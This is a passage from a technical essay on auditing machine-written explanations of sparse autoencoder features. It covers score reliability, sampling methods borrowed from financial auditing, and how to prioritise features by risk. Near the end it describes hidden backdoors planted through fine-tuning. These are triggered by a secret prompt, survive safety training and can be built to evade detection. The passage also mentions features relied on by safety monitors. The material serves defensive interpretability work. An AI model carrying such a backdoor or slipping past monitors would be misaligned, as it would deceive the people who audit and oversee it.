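A normal test of 100 inactive passages can't show that a judge's false alarm rate is as low as 0.01%. Even if the judge makes no false alarms, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 passages without a mistake. Testing the whole dictionary on 100 passages per feature costs $5,880, so testing it on 30,000 per feature would cost about $1.8 million, which is another reason to use near misses.

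The low percentage means that an explanation can have a detection score of 0.95 on a balanced test and still be nearly useless for finding the feature in ordinary data. It doesn't estimate how many explanations are defective, because some of the false alarms in this calculation would be the judge's mistakes, made despite a good explanation.

### Features with gaps that no explanation mentions

An explanation can also fail because the feature itself is unreliable. Someone who reads the passages that activate a feature for harmful requests can't see the harmful requests that leave it inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps in a dictionary of the same size as the one in the running example, with 1 million features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They showed a language model 15 activating passages per feature, without any explanation,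 and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it is active. (The word here describes the feature, whereas in the calculation above it described a judge.)

The study found 1,347 features with an automatic score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity was measured on only ten passages, so a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would get 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, and some of the 82 probably have a higher true sensitivity than their result suggests. Chance is unlikely to explain the 23, because the same feature would get 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tries.

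The generated passages could have been bad imitations, so the researchers had people compare them with the real ones. The annotators saw 102 passages without knowing their origin. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating passages, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. An explanation of such a feature is too broad by the definition in the previous section, but a reviewer would struggle to fix it because people can't see what separates the passages that activate the feature from those that don't.

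The 82 features came from a random sample of 10,000. At that rate, a dictionary of a million would contain about 8,200 high-scoring features that miss at least half of their apparent concept, eight times as many as the team can review. The true number may well be higher, because Tian and colleagues could test only 21% of the sample and found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. The untested features were too rarely active or stopped responding when the researchers shortened their passages.

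One known cause of error is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature for words starting with S that isn't active on "short" or "small" because other features activate on those words instead. They trained several kinds of SAE five times each and measured how often general features failed in this way. The average absorption rate was 0.19 for a common design, 0.07 for their own and 0.04 for a third. The average automatic interpretability score was 0.93 for all three, so it didn't reflect these differences in absorption.

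### Agreement between scores and people

The best-known comparison of automatic scores with human ratings is small. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted 700 passages, from 1 ("not related to the text") to 4 ("describes the activation of the tokens"). They averaged each feature's ratings and calculated the Spearman correlation with its automatic scores. Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The correlation was much lower for two scores that need less compute. It was 0.32 for one based on the similarity between the explanation and each passage, and 0.34 for one based on how much the explanation helps a model predict the passage.

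With 81 features, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection, so fuzzing's lead may be partly due to chance. The rating scale also has no option for explanations that are too broad. If a feature responds only to "don't stop", people could still give the explanation "the word 'stop'" the highest rating on every passage containing "don't stop", so the study can't show whether overly broad explanations get lower scores.

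A correlation of 0.69 is useful but leaves many mistakes. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, about 47% of the lowest-scoring tenth of features would also be in the lowest tenth by human rating, compared with 10% by chance. In the running example, the lowest-scoring 100,000 features would include about 47,000 of the 100,000 that people would rate worst, and the other 53,000 would be spread over the rest of the dictionary. With detection alone, the overlap would be about 39%.

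Newer studies report closer agreement, but on different tasks. Jin and colleagues had three annotators do the same work as the language models. For each of 30 features, an annotator read 15 activating passages, wrote an explanation, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. On average, 97.3% of an annotator's 450 predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, which worked from a machine-written explanation. The feature scores calculated from the human and machine predictions agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.74 that ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 between annotators.

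These two figures are compatible. At 97.3% agreement, an annotator differs from the model on about 12 of 450 passages, so the two made identical predictions for at least 18 of the 30 features. The correlation depends on the few features where their predictions differed. The annotators also never judged the machine's explanations. If a person and a model both wrongly thought that a feature responded to every "stop", their predictions would still agree.

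In *From Input to Output*, two researchers rated 40 features without knowing the automatic scores. Their ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.809 and 0.777 with the study's functional score, a language model's rating from 1 to 5 of how well an explanation connects a feature's inputs with its effects. When the ratings were reduced to pass or fail, the score agreed with one researcher on 38 features and with the other on 37. This is good evidence for the functional score, which comes from a model given evidence about both inputs and effects, but it doesn't validate detection or fuzzing. When two language models applied the functional score to a larger set of features, they agreed on only 80.4% of the pass decisions, so the choice of model still matters.

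### Whether a score survives a second run

If a feature's score changes whenever the team repeats the procedure, the score is weak evidence about that feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change for SAEs trained on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with up to 267 features per experiment. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time and scored the same features again. To test the effect of the choice of passages, they randomly selected ten of each feature's 100 most strongly activating passages, wrote and scored an explanation, and did this five times.

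They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the stable differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's score from one run to the next. The ICC is 0.5 when the two variances are equal. In the study, values below 0.5 count as poor and values of at least 0.75 count as good. The table gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

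| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of example passages | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| Corpus (collection of text) | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

A detection score hardly depended on which of two models wrote the explanation, or on its exact wording, as long as the passages stayed the same. With new passages, most of the differences between features disappeared. An ICC of 0.18 means that the random fluctuation in a feature's score was about twice as large as the typical stable difference between features. (The slightly negative values for simulation are estimates of a quantity close to zero.)

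The explanations changed little between draws. One feature of Pythia-160M received nearly identical explanations in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. A team therefore can't tell whether a score is stable by comparing the texts of repeated explanations.

Low values for the corpus are harder to interpret. A feature that responds to programming terms should score differently on computer code than on Wikipedia, and that difference is real information about the feature. But the rankings also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text, so specialization is a less likely reason.

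Rankings matter most to a team that wants to pick features from the top or bottom of a list. van der Ben and colleagues measured the overlap between top-ten lists from different draws as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. For detection and simulation, the overlap was close to or below what random lists would give. Two random lists of ten from about 240 features share 0.4 features on average, so the top ten from one draw barely helped predict the top ten from another. Rewording the explanations had a much smaller effect. On Apertus-8B, about nine of the top ten features stayed the same.

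Each detection score in this study used only twenty passages, ten active and ten inactive, so a different answer on one passage moved the score by 0.05. On Pythia-160M, the standard deviation of the scores across features within one draw was only 0.05 to 0.06, or about one passage. Fuzzing barely beat guessing on that model, averaging 0.53 to 0.57 where guessing gives 0.5. That may be why it looks so unstable here, although it agreed best with people in the study by Paulo and colleagues, who used far more passages per feature. The running example uses 100 passages per feature, five times as many as this study, so its scores should be steadier.

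### High scores without reading the explanation

A score can also be perfectly stable but reveal little about the explanation if something else in the test gives away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such clues in the data behind several public pipelines. The main example is 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small.

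In these runs, a scorer receives 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones, all with some tokens marked. In each active passage, the software marks the tokens where the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak in that passage. In each inactive passage, it marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens that the software leaves unmarked, so inactive passages have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

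A rule that only counts marks can exploit this. It is given the number of marks on the inactive passages and accepts every passage with a different number. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on active and inactive passages, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the explanations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models were not given that number. But a version of the rule without it still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, while the models reached 0.844. On a much smaller set of runs for a Gemma model, it had no clear advantage.

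Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of the active ones peak on the ninth token because the software cuts each passage around the peak. Predicting activity only on the ninth token, without using the explanation, gives an average simulation score of 0.732. Jev, a commercial model that uses the explanation, scored 0.478 on a subset of these features.

This doesn't prove that the language models used the clues. To find out, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing test so that active and inactive passages had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two original scorers, fell by only 0.001, so it had evidently relied on the text. The other scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active passage when the middle token was unmarked, so it may have relied on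 position. Chen couldn't run the same experiment on Gemini because Google had retired the model.

The published rankings of features and dictionaries could still be right. Jev ranked 49 features similarly on the stored passages and on new ones without the position clue (Spearman correlation 0.732), and a test planned in advance didn't show that the clue had distorted the ranking. But in all 200 attempts, the same test also missed a position clue that Chen had planted deliberately, so it could easily have missed a problem in the published rankings. The study of repeated draws couldn't have found one either, because a clue that is present in every run adds no variation between runs.

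A more direct check is to score each feature with another feature's explanation. On the new passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The scores with the right explanations are low, but almost all of each score depends on the explanation. A score of 0.73 would be much less useful if it stayed the same after shuffling.

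### Good explanations of random networks

Even an accurate explanation score may not show that the feature matters to the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on untrained copies with random weights. In many settings, the usual measures of SAE quality and the automatic explanation scores were too similar to distinguish the trained models from the random ones. According to Chen's summary, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that random feature directions also scored close to trained ones.

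An explanation can be correct without revealing anything the network has learned. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find a direction that is active on the word "stop". "The word 'stop'" is then a correct explanation and deserves a high score, but it describes only the input text.

Tests of effects may do better here. Paulo and colleagues found that intervention scores differed clearly between the features of a trained SAE and those of a randomly initialized one, especially when the interventions were stronger. A high detection score is therefore only part of the evidence for a team that wants to steer a model or find out what it has learned.

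### Why agreement on passages doesn't make a stable ranking

People and models can agree on 97% of passages even when the list of top features changes completely from one draw to the next. This happens because most explanations do well on most passages, which leaves only small differences between features to measure.

Suppose that a perfectly consistent scorer tests every explanation in a dictionary. If it had unlimited passages, the scores would average 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.02. With only 20 passages per feature, the luck of the draw adds a standard deviation of about 0.057 to each score:

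ICC = 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.057²) ≈ 0.11

This ICC is as low as many of those that van der Ben and colleagues measured, even though the scorer is perfectly consistent. With 100 passages, as in the running example, the ICC would be 0.38. If the true scores instead averaged 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.15, even the 20-passage test would have an ICC of about 0.73. The same procedure can therefore separate clearly bad explanations from good ones but be unable to rank the good ones.

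Scores can therefore be used to sort a dictionary's features into a few broad groups, such as below 0.6, from 0.6 to 0.8, and above 0.8. They aren't precise enough to show that an explanation scoring 0.96 is better than one scoring 0.93. Averages over thousands of features are much steadier than individual scores, but averaging doesn't correct for a clue or an easy test that raises all the scores together. A team can compare averages only if it computed them with the same passages, scorer and settings.

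A low score is a reason to review a feature, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. The feature may be easier to describe by its effects, or the examples drawn for scoring may have been unrepresentative. When Tian and colleagues inspected features with low automatic scores but high sensitivity, most looked interpretable, and they attributed the low scores to noise in the automatic evaluation. High-scoring explanations can also be wrong, so the team has to review some of those features too. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the explanation has a 90% chance of being right. The team can only learn how many explanations with that score have a defect by having people review a sample of them.

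The team can check how stable its scores are before using them. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the pipeline with new draws and checking for an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between top lists of at least twice the chance level. Five runs on a random 1,000 features would cost the team about $64, and one more round of scoring with shuffled explanations would cost about $13. Since the team cares most about bad explanations, it should compare the 100 lowest-scoring features from each run. Two such lists would share about 10 features by chance, and the recommended minimum is about 19. That is a low standard, because at that minimum about four-fifths of the list would still change with every draw.

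## Choosing features at random

If the team picks its 1,000 features at random, it can estimate the share of defective explanations without relying on any automatic score. Unstable scores and easy tests can't distort a random selection. The selection should not depend on the text of the explanations either, because an explanation can score well and still mislead.

Financial auditors have a similar problem. They can't check every invoice, so they follow detailed rules for sampling. The international standard is ISA 530. *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), from the External Reporting Board (XRB), is New Zealand's current version and conforms to the international text. *AS 2315* covers audits under the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Both documents cover questions that also come up when reviewing explanations, such as what to do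 with an item that nobody can check.

### The procedure

1. The team fixes the list. It saves all million feature numbers with the exact explanation of each. If someone reruns the explainer later, the result still applies only to the saved explanations.
2. It writes down what counts as a defect (here, a verdict of 2 or less on the scale from 0 to 4) and how it will count features that reviewers can't judge.
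3. A program draws 1,000 different feature numbers, with the same chance for each. The team records the program and its seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that anyone can repeat the draw.
4. People review every feature in the sample.
5. The team reports the share of defects with an interval, and the number of features that reviewers couldn't judge.

The sample should be drawn after the explanations are finished. If the people who produce the explanations knew the sample in advance, they could polish those 1,000 and leave the rest alone. The team should also commit to a random seed before seeing the list it produces, or someone could keep drawing until the list looked easy. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) includes a form on which auditors enter the definition of an error, the sample size and the acceptable number of errors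 before they select anything, and another form with a line for the seed.

Browsing a website and picking 1,000 features that seem typical is not random selection. XRB calls this haphazard and rules it out for statistical sampling, which requires a known probability of selection for every item. Taking every 1,000th feature from a random starting point usually works, but not if the list has a repeating pattern. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a guide for evaluators, describes a payroll on which every 25th employee is a supervisor. If a list of features cycled through a model's 64 layers, taking every 1,000th feature would sample only eight layers.

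The estimate is the share of defects in the sample S:

θ̂ = (1/n) · Σ D_i, summed over the n features in S

Every feature has an inclusion probability of n/N, or 0.001. Averaged over all the samples that the program could draw, the estimate is therefore

(1/n) · Σ D_i · (n/N) = (1/N) · Σ D_i = θ

with the sums now over the whole dictionary. No score appears anywhere in this calculation, so the estimate is right on average even if the scores are worthless. It can still miss in a single draw because of bad luck, and it can miss in every draw if the reviewers make mistakes.

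### How precise 1,000 reviews are

Suppose the reviewers find 200 defects, or 20%. The usual 95% interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 · √(0.20 · 0.80 / 1,000) = 0.20 ± 0.025

The team can report that between 17.5% and 22.5% of the explanations are defective, or 175,000 to 225,000 features. If it repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true share. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many reviews.

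The size of the dictionary hardly affects the precision of the estimate. With 16,000 features instead of a million, the same 1,000 reviews would give an interval of plus or minus 2.4 points. XRB and PCAOB both tell auditors that the number of items in a population has little or no effect on the sample size they need, unless the population is small.

Published studies of features have used much smaller samples. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five people rated 150 randomly chosen features of Pythia-2.8B, split between two kinds of SAE. They saw the features in random order and didn't know which kind each came from. With 75 features of each kind, the margin of error can reach plus or minus 11 percentage points. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters inspected 30 random features per SAE, so the margin can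 reach 18 points. Samples of this size can reveal a large difference between dictionaries, but they give only a rough estimate of the overall failure rate in either.

A random sample of 1,000 features also lets the team test its detection scores. If 500 of the sampled features score above 0.8 and 50 of those have defective explanations, the defect rate in that group is 10%, plus or minus 2.6 points. A group that makes up only 5% of the dictionary will have about 50 features in the sample, so a defect rate of 20% would be uncertain by plus or minus 11 points. A team that needs precise figures for small groups can sample each group separately, at different rates.

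None of these intervals account for reviewers' mistakes. GAO's older guide explains the difference between precision and accuracy with the example of a sample of men weighed on a scale that is one pound off. A larger sample gives a more precise average, but the average is still wrong by a pound. Auditors call the risk of such errors nonsampling risk.

The correction based on planted cases deals with it, at a price. If q is the flagged share, c the share of defects caught and f the share of sound explanations flagged, the standard error of the corrected estimate is roughly

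(1/(c − f)) · √( SE(q)² + θ² · SE(c)² + (1 − θ)² · SE(f)² )

For the reviewers in the earlier example, c is 0.70 and f is 0.05, each measured on 100 planted cases. If the true share of defects is 20%, they will flag about 18% of the sample. The correction brings the estimate back to 20%, but widens the interval from plus or minus 2.5 points to plus or minus 7. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, because that rate applies to the large majority of explanations that are sound. Planting 400 sound explanations instead of 100 would take 15 more hours and narrow the interval to plus or minus 5.3 points. Spending those hours on more features from the dictionary would help much less at that stage.

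### No defects found, and rare defects missed

If the reviewers find no defects at all, the formula for the interval breaks down and gives zero plus or minus zero. The team can instead ask how high the true share could be before a clean sample became implausible. The chance of drawing 1,000 sound explanations is (1 − θ)^1,000. Setting it to 5% gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%

If reviewers find no defects in n randomly chosen explanations, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no defects is therefore compatible with 3,000 defective explanations in the dictionary, or about 4,300 if reviewers catch only 70% of the defective explanations they check.

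Small samples leave considerable uncertainty. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), language models judged 25 features from each of three SAEs and gave a concept label to all 25 from the ordinary SAE. By the same arithmetic, up to 11% of that SAE's features could still have no recognizable concept.

Rare defects can also matter more than their number suggests. Suppose 100 of the million features are dangerous to misunderstand, and all 100 have wrong explanations. Each has a 99.9% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of meeting at least one is

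1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

To raise it to 95%, the team would have to review about 29,500 features, which would take 1,475 hours. If reviewers recognize only 70% of such defects, the team would have to review about 42,000.

| Random reviews | Cost at three minutes each | Interval if 20% are defective | Upper bound if none are found | Chance of meeting one of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $350 | ± 7.8 points | 3% | 1% |
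| 1,000 | $3,500 | ± 2.5 points | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | $35,000 | ± 0.8 points | 0.03% | 63% |
| 29,500 | $103,000 | ± 0.5 points | 0.01% | 95% |

Auditors call this kind of search discovery sampling and use it to look for fraud. They choose a rate that would be intolerable and the probability they want of finding at least one case if the rate is that high. They then examine random items until they find a case or finish the sample. In GAO's example, 1% of 500 records contain errors, and evaluators need to examine 225 records, nearly half the file, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five errors.

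Reviewers save work by stopping at the first dangerous defect. If a million features contained 100 of them, reviewers would find the first after about 9,900 reviews on average. But the guide overstates the result when it says that a single error shows a rate at least as high as the intolerable one. If only one of the 500 records contained an error, the rate would be a fifth of the intolerable one, yet a sample of 225 would still include that record 45% of the time.

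The guide also says that auditors want a sample to be representative, find as many errors as possible, include the items of highest value, and be impossible to predict. No single sample can do all four as well as possible. A simple random sample is representative and hard to predict, but it finds few of the errors. At a 20% defect rate, the team's 1,000 reviews would find about 200 of the 200,000 defects. If the team can name the 100 dangerous features in advance, it should review all of them instead of relying on a random sample to include them. The PCAOB requires auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and to sample only from the others.

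### Setting a limit in advance

Often a team only has to decide whether the dictionary is good enough to use and doesn't need the exact share of defects. Auditors make this kind of decision with attribute sampling, in which each item either passes or fails. They set a tolerable rate, the highest error rate they would accept, and then choose a sample large enough to show that the true rate is probably lower.

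In a PCAOB example, an auditor with a tolerable error rate of 5% may accept a sample of 60 items with no errors. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would have no errors only 4.6% of the time. If the sample has two or more errors, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high. GAO uses 58 items for 95% confidence and 45 for 90%, and its 90% table allows one error in 78 items or four in 158.

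These samples require few reviews, but they work only if errors are very rare. Suppose 2% of a dictionary's explanations are defective and the team tolerates 5%. A sample of 58 will contain at least one defect 69% of the time, so the team will usually reject a dictionary that it should accept. Auditors therefore estimate the error rate before they start, and take a larger sample if the estimate is close to the tolerable rate. With 1,000 reviews, the team can accept up to 38 defects and still be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. A dictionary with a 2% defect rate would almost always pass. One with a 4% rate would fail more often than not, because it would produce 40 defects on average.

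The tolerable defect rate depends on how people will use the explanations. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when auditors rely heavily on the sample, and allows 10% or more when they have other evidence. Similarly, a team could accept more defects in a dictionary that researchers browse for ideas to test than in one that a filter uses without further checks.

### Sampling in proportion to size

An error in a $50,000 invoice usually matters more than one in a $50 invoice. Auditors therefore often sample dollars instead of invoices, a method called monetary unit sampling. For example, an auditor might pick a random dollar from the first $10,000 in a ledger, take every 10,000th dollar after it, and check the invoice that each selected dollar belongs to. A $5,000 invoice then has a 50% chance of selection, and a $50 invoice has a 0.5% chance.

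Features have no price, but the team can measure their size in other ways. One is how often they fire. Let a_i be the number of tokens on which feature i is active in a large body of text. The team draws 1,000 activations at random from all those in the text and reviews the feature behind each one. The share of defects among the draws then estimates

θ_a = Σ a_i · D_i / Σ a_i

A frequent feature can be drawn several times. The team reviews it once but counts the verdict once for each draw. GAO treats repeats the same way in an example where evaluators draw 20 random numbers to choose among offices that pay claims. Four of the numbers select New York, the office with the most claims, and the evaluators keep all four.

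Another measure of size is how much a feature changes the model's outputs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses zero ablation, which sets a feature to zero and measures the damage. The study tested explanations of the 100 features whose removal did the most damage and of 100 random active ones. Results for the top 100 describe only those features. If the team samples in proportion to damage, every feature with some effect can be selected, and the result applies to the dictionary's total effect.

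The choice of size can change the answer a great deal. The table uses invented numbers for three groups of features.

| Group | Number of features | Share of firings | Share of effect on outputs | Defective explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10,000 | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Occasional | 690,000 | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Rare | 300,000 | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| **Whole dictionary** | 1,000,000 | | | **20% by feature, 9% by firing, 13% by effect** |

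All three totals are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who looks up a random feature will find a defective explanation 20% of the time. For someone who reads a text with an explanation beside each firing, 9% of the explanations shown will be defective. Features with defective explanations account for 13% of the dictionary's total effect. A company that reported 9% as "the error rate of our explanations" would understate the share of features with defective explanations by more than half.

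Some evidence suggests that important features are easier to understand. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of SAE features from 0 to 100. A circuit is a set of features that together perform a task. Randomly chosen features averaged 62.3 and 81.5 in the circuits for two tasks, and 52.8 in the whole dictionary. The crowdworkers rated the features, not machine-written explanations of them, so explanations may not follow the same pattern.

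The team can also count partial errors, as auditors do. If an invoice for $1,000 should have been for $900, auditors record an error of 10%. If half of a feature's firings are on "stop" after "don't" and half are on "stop" after "won't", an explanation that covers only "don't" would count as an error of 0.5 instead of 1. If the team draws features in proportion to how often they fire, the average error estimates the share of all firings that the explanations fail to cover.

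However, sampling by size can miss items whose recorded size is far too small. GAO recommends monetary unit sampling mainly for finding amounts that are too high, because an invoice recorded at $10 that should have been $10,000 has almost no chance of selection. A feature that fires only when a model is hiding something would also be unlikely to be selected if its size were measured on ordinary text. Effects are also harder to add up than dollars. Two features may do the same job, so removing either one does little damage, and removing a feature sometimes improves the model's predictions, which would give it a negative size. The team has to decide how to handle such cases before drawing the sample.

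### How a random sample goes wrong

The most tempting mistake is to skip a feature because its passages won't load or the reviewer can't make sense of them, and to review the next one in the list instead. GAO warns evaluators against replacing missing files this way, because a file may be missing for a reason, such as fraud. Choosing the replacement at random doesn't solve the problem, since it only adds more items that are easy to find.

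XRB allows an auditor to replace a sampled item only if the test doesn't apply to it. For example, an auditor testing whether payments were authorized can replace a properly voided check. If the test applies but the auditor can't carry out either it or a suitable alternative, the item counts as an error. For features, an accidental duplicate in the list would justify a replacement, but a confusing feature would not. A feature with no clear pattern doesn't need replacing either, because the review form has a separate answer for it.

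Suppose reviewers judge 940 of the 1,000 features and find 150 defective. If the team ignores the other 60, it will report a defect rate of 16%. The rate in the full sample is 15% if none of the 60 are defective and 21% if all of them are, so the team should report that range. It can leave the 60 unresolved only if its decision would be the same at 21%.

Dropping features that rarely fire is more common. The raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* skipped features that didn't activate at least once in 100,000 inputs, and the study excluded them from its percentages. This is reasonable if the question is about live features, but in the table above, leaving out the 300,000 rare features would lower the defect rate from 20% to 15%. A team can also drop features without noticing. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that the choice of text determines which features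 they could score, so a list of "all features with a score" already omits some.

Rare features are probably harder to explain. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) attributes 18% of the apparent explanation errors it analyzed to features that were active less than 0.001% of the time and so provided too few examples. It attributes another 43.5% to poor automatic labels that were used as the correct answers. These are shares of the errors, not error rates, so they don't show how much more often explanations of rare features fail. If the team can't review features that have no examples, it should state how many it left out and limit its claim to the rest.

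Changing the definition of a defect midway can ruin the result even if every feature gets a review. Suppose reviewers find 100 defects in the first 500 features, decide that they have been too strict, and find 60 in the next 500. The combined rate of 16% isn't a valid estimate under either definition. If the only change is that a verdict of 2 no longer counts as a defect, the team can recalculate the rate from the recorded verdicts. If reviewers have changed their idea of what makes an explanation vague, they have to review the first 500 again.

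Teams may also be tempted to extend the sample after a disappointing result. GAO tells auditors that this is generally not appropriate unless they planned for it. Suppose a team tolerates a 5% defect rate and reviews 58 features. It finds one defect, so the dictionary fails. The team then adds 35 features, because one defect in 93 would have been acceptable if it had planned on 93 from the start. If the true defect rate is exactly 5%, the extension raises the probability of accepting the dictionary from 5.1% to 7.7%, and further extensions would raise it again. A team that may want a second stage should set the sample size and the number of defects allowed for both stages before drawing any features.

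## Choosing features by risk

Selection by risk goes directly to features such as the 100 in the team's safety monitor, which a random sample would probably miss. The risk of feature i is the product p_i · h_i, the chance that its explanation is wrong times the harm if people rely on it. The harm depends on two things:

h_i = e_i · c_i

Here e_i is the number of decisions that would go wrong if the explanation is wrong, and c_i is the average loss from one such decision. e_i is small for an explanation that a researcher looks up twice a year, but it may be in the thousands for one used to decide which conversations a monitor passes to a human.

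Harm usually affects this product more than doubt does, because it varies more. Among explanations with different scores, p might range from 0.05 to 0.6, a factor of 12, while harm can differ by a factor of 10,000 between a feature that nobody uses and one inside a monitor. A feature with p = 0.05 and h = 1,000 has a risk of 50, and one with p = 0.6 and h = 20 has a risk of 12, so the team should review the first feature before the second, even though its explanation is more likely to be right. Nobody can estimate harm to within a few percent, but it is enough to sort features into bands of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The team can estimate p for each range of scores from a random sample.

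The team can't judge the harm of a million features one at a time, so it needs signals that a computer can read for all of them.

### Signals that a feature matters

The easiest signal to use is the wording of the explanation. The team can search for "deceive", "weapon" or "password", or have a language model read every explanation and pick those that concern safety. Many of the features found this way will only represent a topic. A feature explained as "deception" may be active on detective novels but not when the model itself misleads someone. The search also misses any feature whose explanation leaves out the important part. For example, a search for "John" would miss the neuron that Shone and Dunlap found to promote that name.

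A feature's effect on the model's output doesn't depend on how its explanation is worded. The team can remove the feature and measure how much the model's predictions change. It can also amplify the feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations and read what the model writes. The two tests can disagree because removing a feature does nothing on text where it is inactive, but amplifying it there may have a large effect. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends more on a neuron the more strongly it fires, so a removal test should use passages with strong activations instead of an average over ordinary text.

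Testing every feature this way takes a lot of computing, so researchers are looking for shortcuts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether amplifying it will change the model's behavior. If that holds up, a team could rank the features in a dictionary by their connections and run the full test only on the highest-ranked ones.

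The third signal is a change in activity after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Comparing a model with the version it came from is called model diffing. Anthropic compares this to the "diff" tools that let programmers review the 50 lines an update changed instead of rereading a million. The team runs both versions on the same text and ranks features by how much their average activity has changed. Behavior that the original model already had won't show up in the ranking.

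Backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, are a harder case. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a fine-tune can plant one that survives standard safety training, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger never sees the behavior. If the text used to compare the two models lacks the trigger, the features that respond to it may not change. Some methods therefore compare the models' weights instead of their activity. The study also tests each method on backdoors built to evade it, because someone who plants a backdoor may know how auditors look for one.

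If the team already has examples of a bad behavior, it can ask which features contributed to it. Let m be the quantity of interest, such as how much more likely the model made a false answer than a true one. A simple estimate of feature i's contribution is

contribution of i ≈ a_i · (∂m/∂a_i)

where a_i is the feature's activation and the derivative is how fast m rises as the activation rises. A feature with an activation of 8 and a derivative of 0.05 contributes about 0.4. One pass forward through the network and one backward give this estimate for every feature at once. Arora and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind for neurons. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, which can fail for large activations, and the method can't find features behind a behavior that nobody has noticed.

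The last signal is whether a deployed system, such as a monitor, uses the feature. The team only has to read the monitor's list of features to check this, but it can't use the list to find features that the monitor should have included. Explanations can help people choose a monitor's features. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to flag harmful text. The neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or by similarity, but a classifier that had learned from labeled examples usually did better still.

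The table gives only order-of-magnitude estimates of what each signal costs for the million features, at the token price implied by the detection scores.

| Signal | What the team runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A language model reads each explanation, about 100 tokens with instructions | $34 |
| Effect on output | The model writes ten passages of 100 tokens per feature, and a judge model reads them | $680 or more |
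| Change after fine-tuning | Both versions of the model process the same 10 million tokens | $7 |
| Contribution to a behavior | A forward and a backward pass over 400 transcripts of 2,000 tokens | Under $1 |
| Use in a monitor | Nothing | $0 |

Even the most expensive signal costs less than the $3,500 the team will spend on human reviews. Collecting 400 good transcripts of a behavior may cost far more than processing them.

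Because each signal misses different features, the team should keep every feature that appears on at least one list. Suppose three signals each catch half of the dangerous features, independently of each other. Combining the lists this way would keep 87.5% of the dangerous features, while a funnel that requires a feature to pass all three filters in turn would keep only 12.5%.

### From a whole dictionary to a short list

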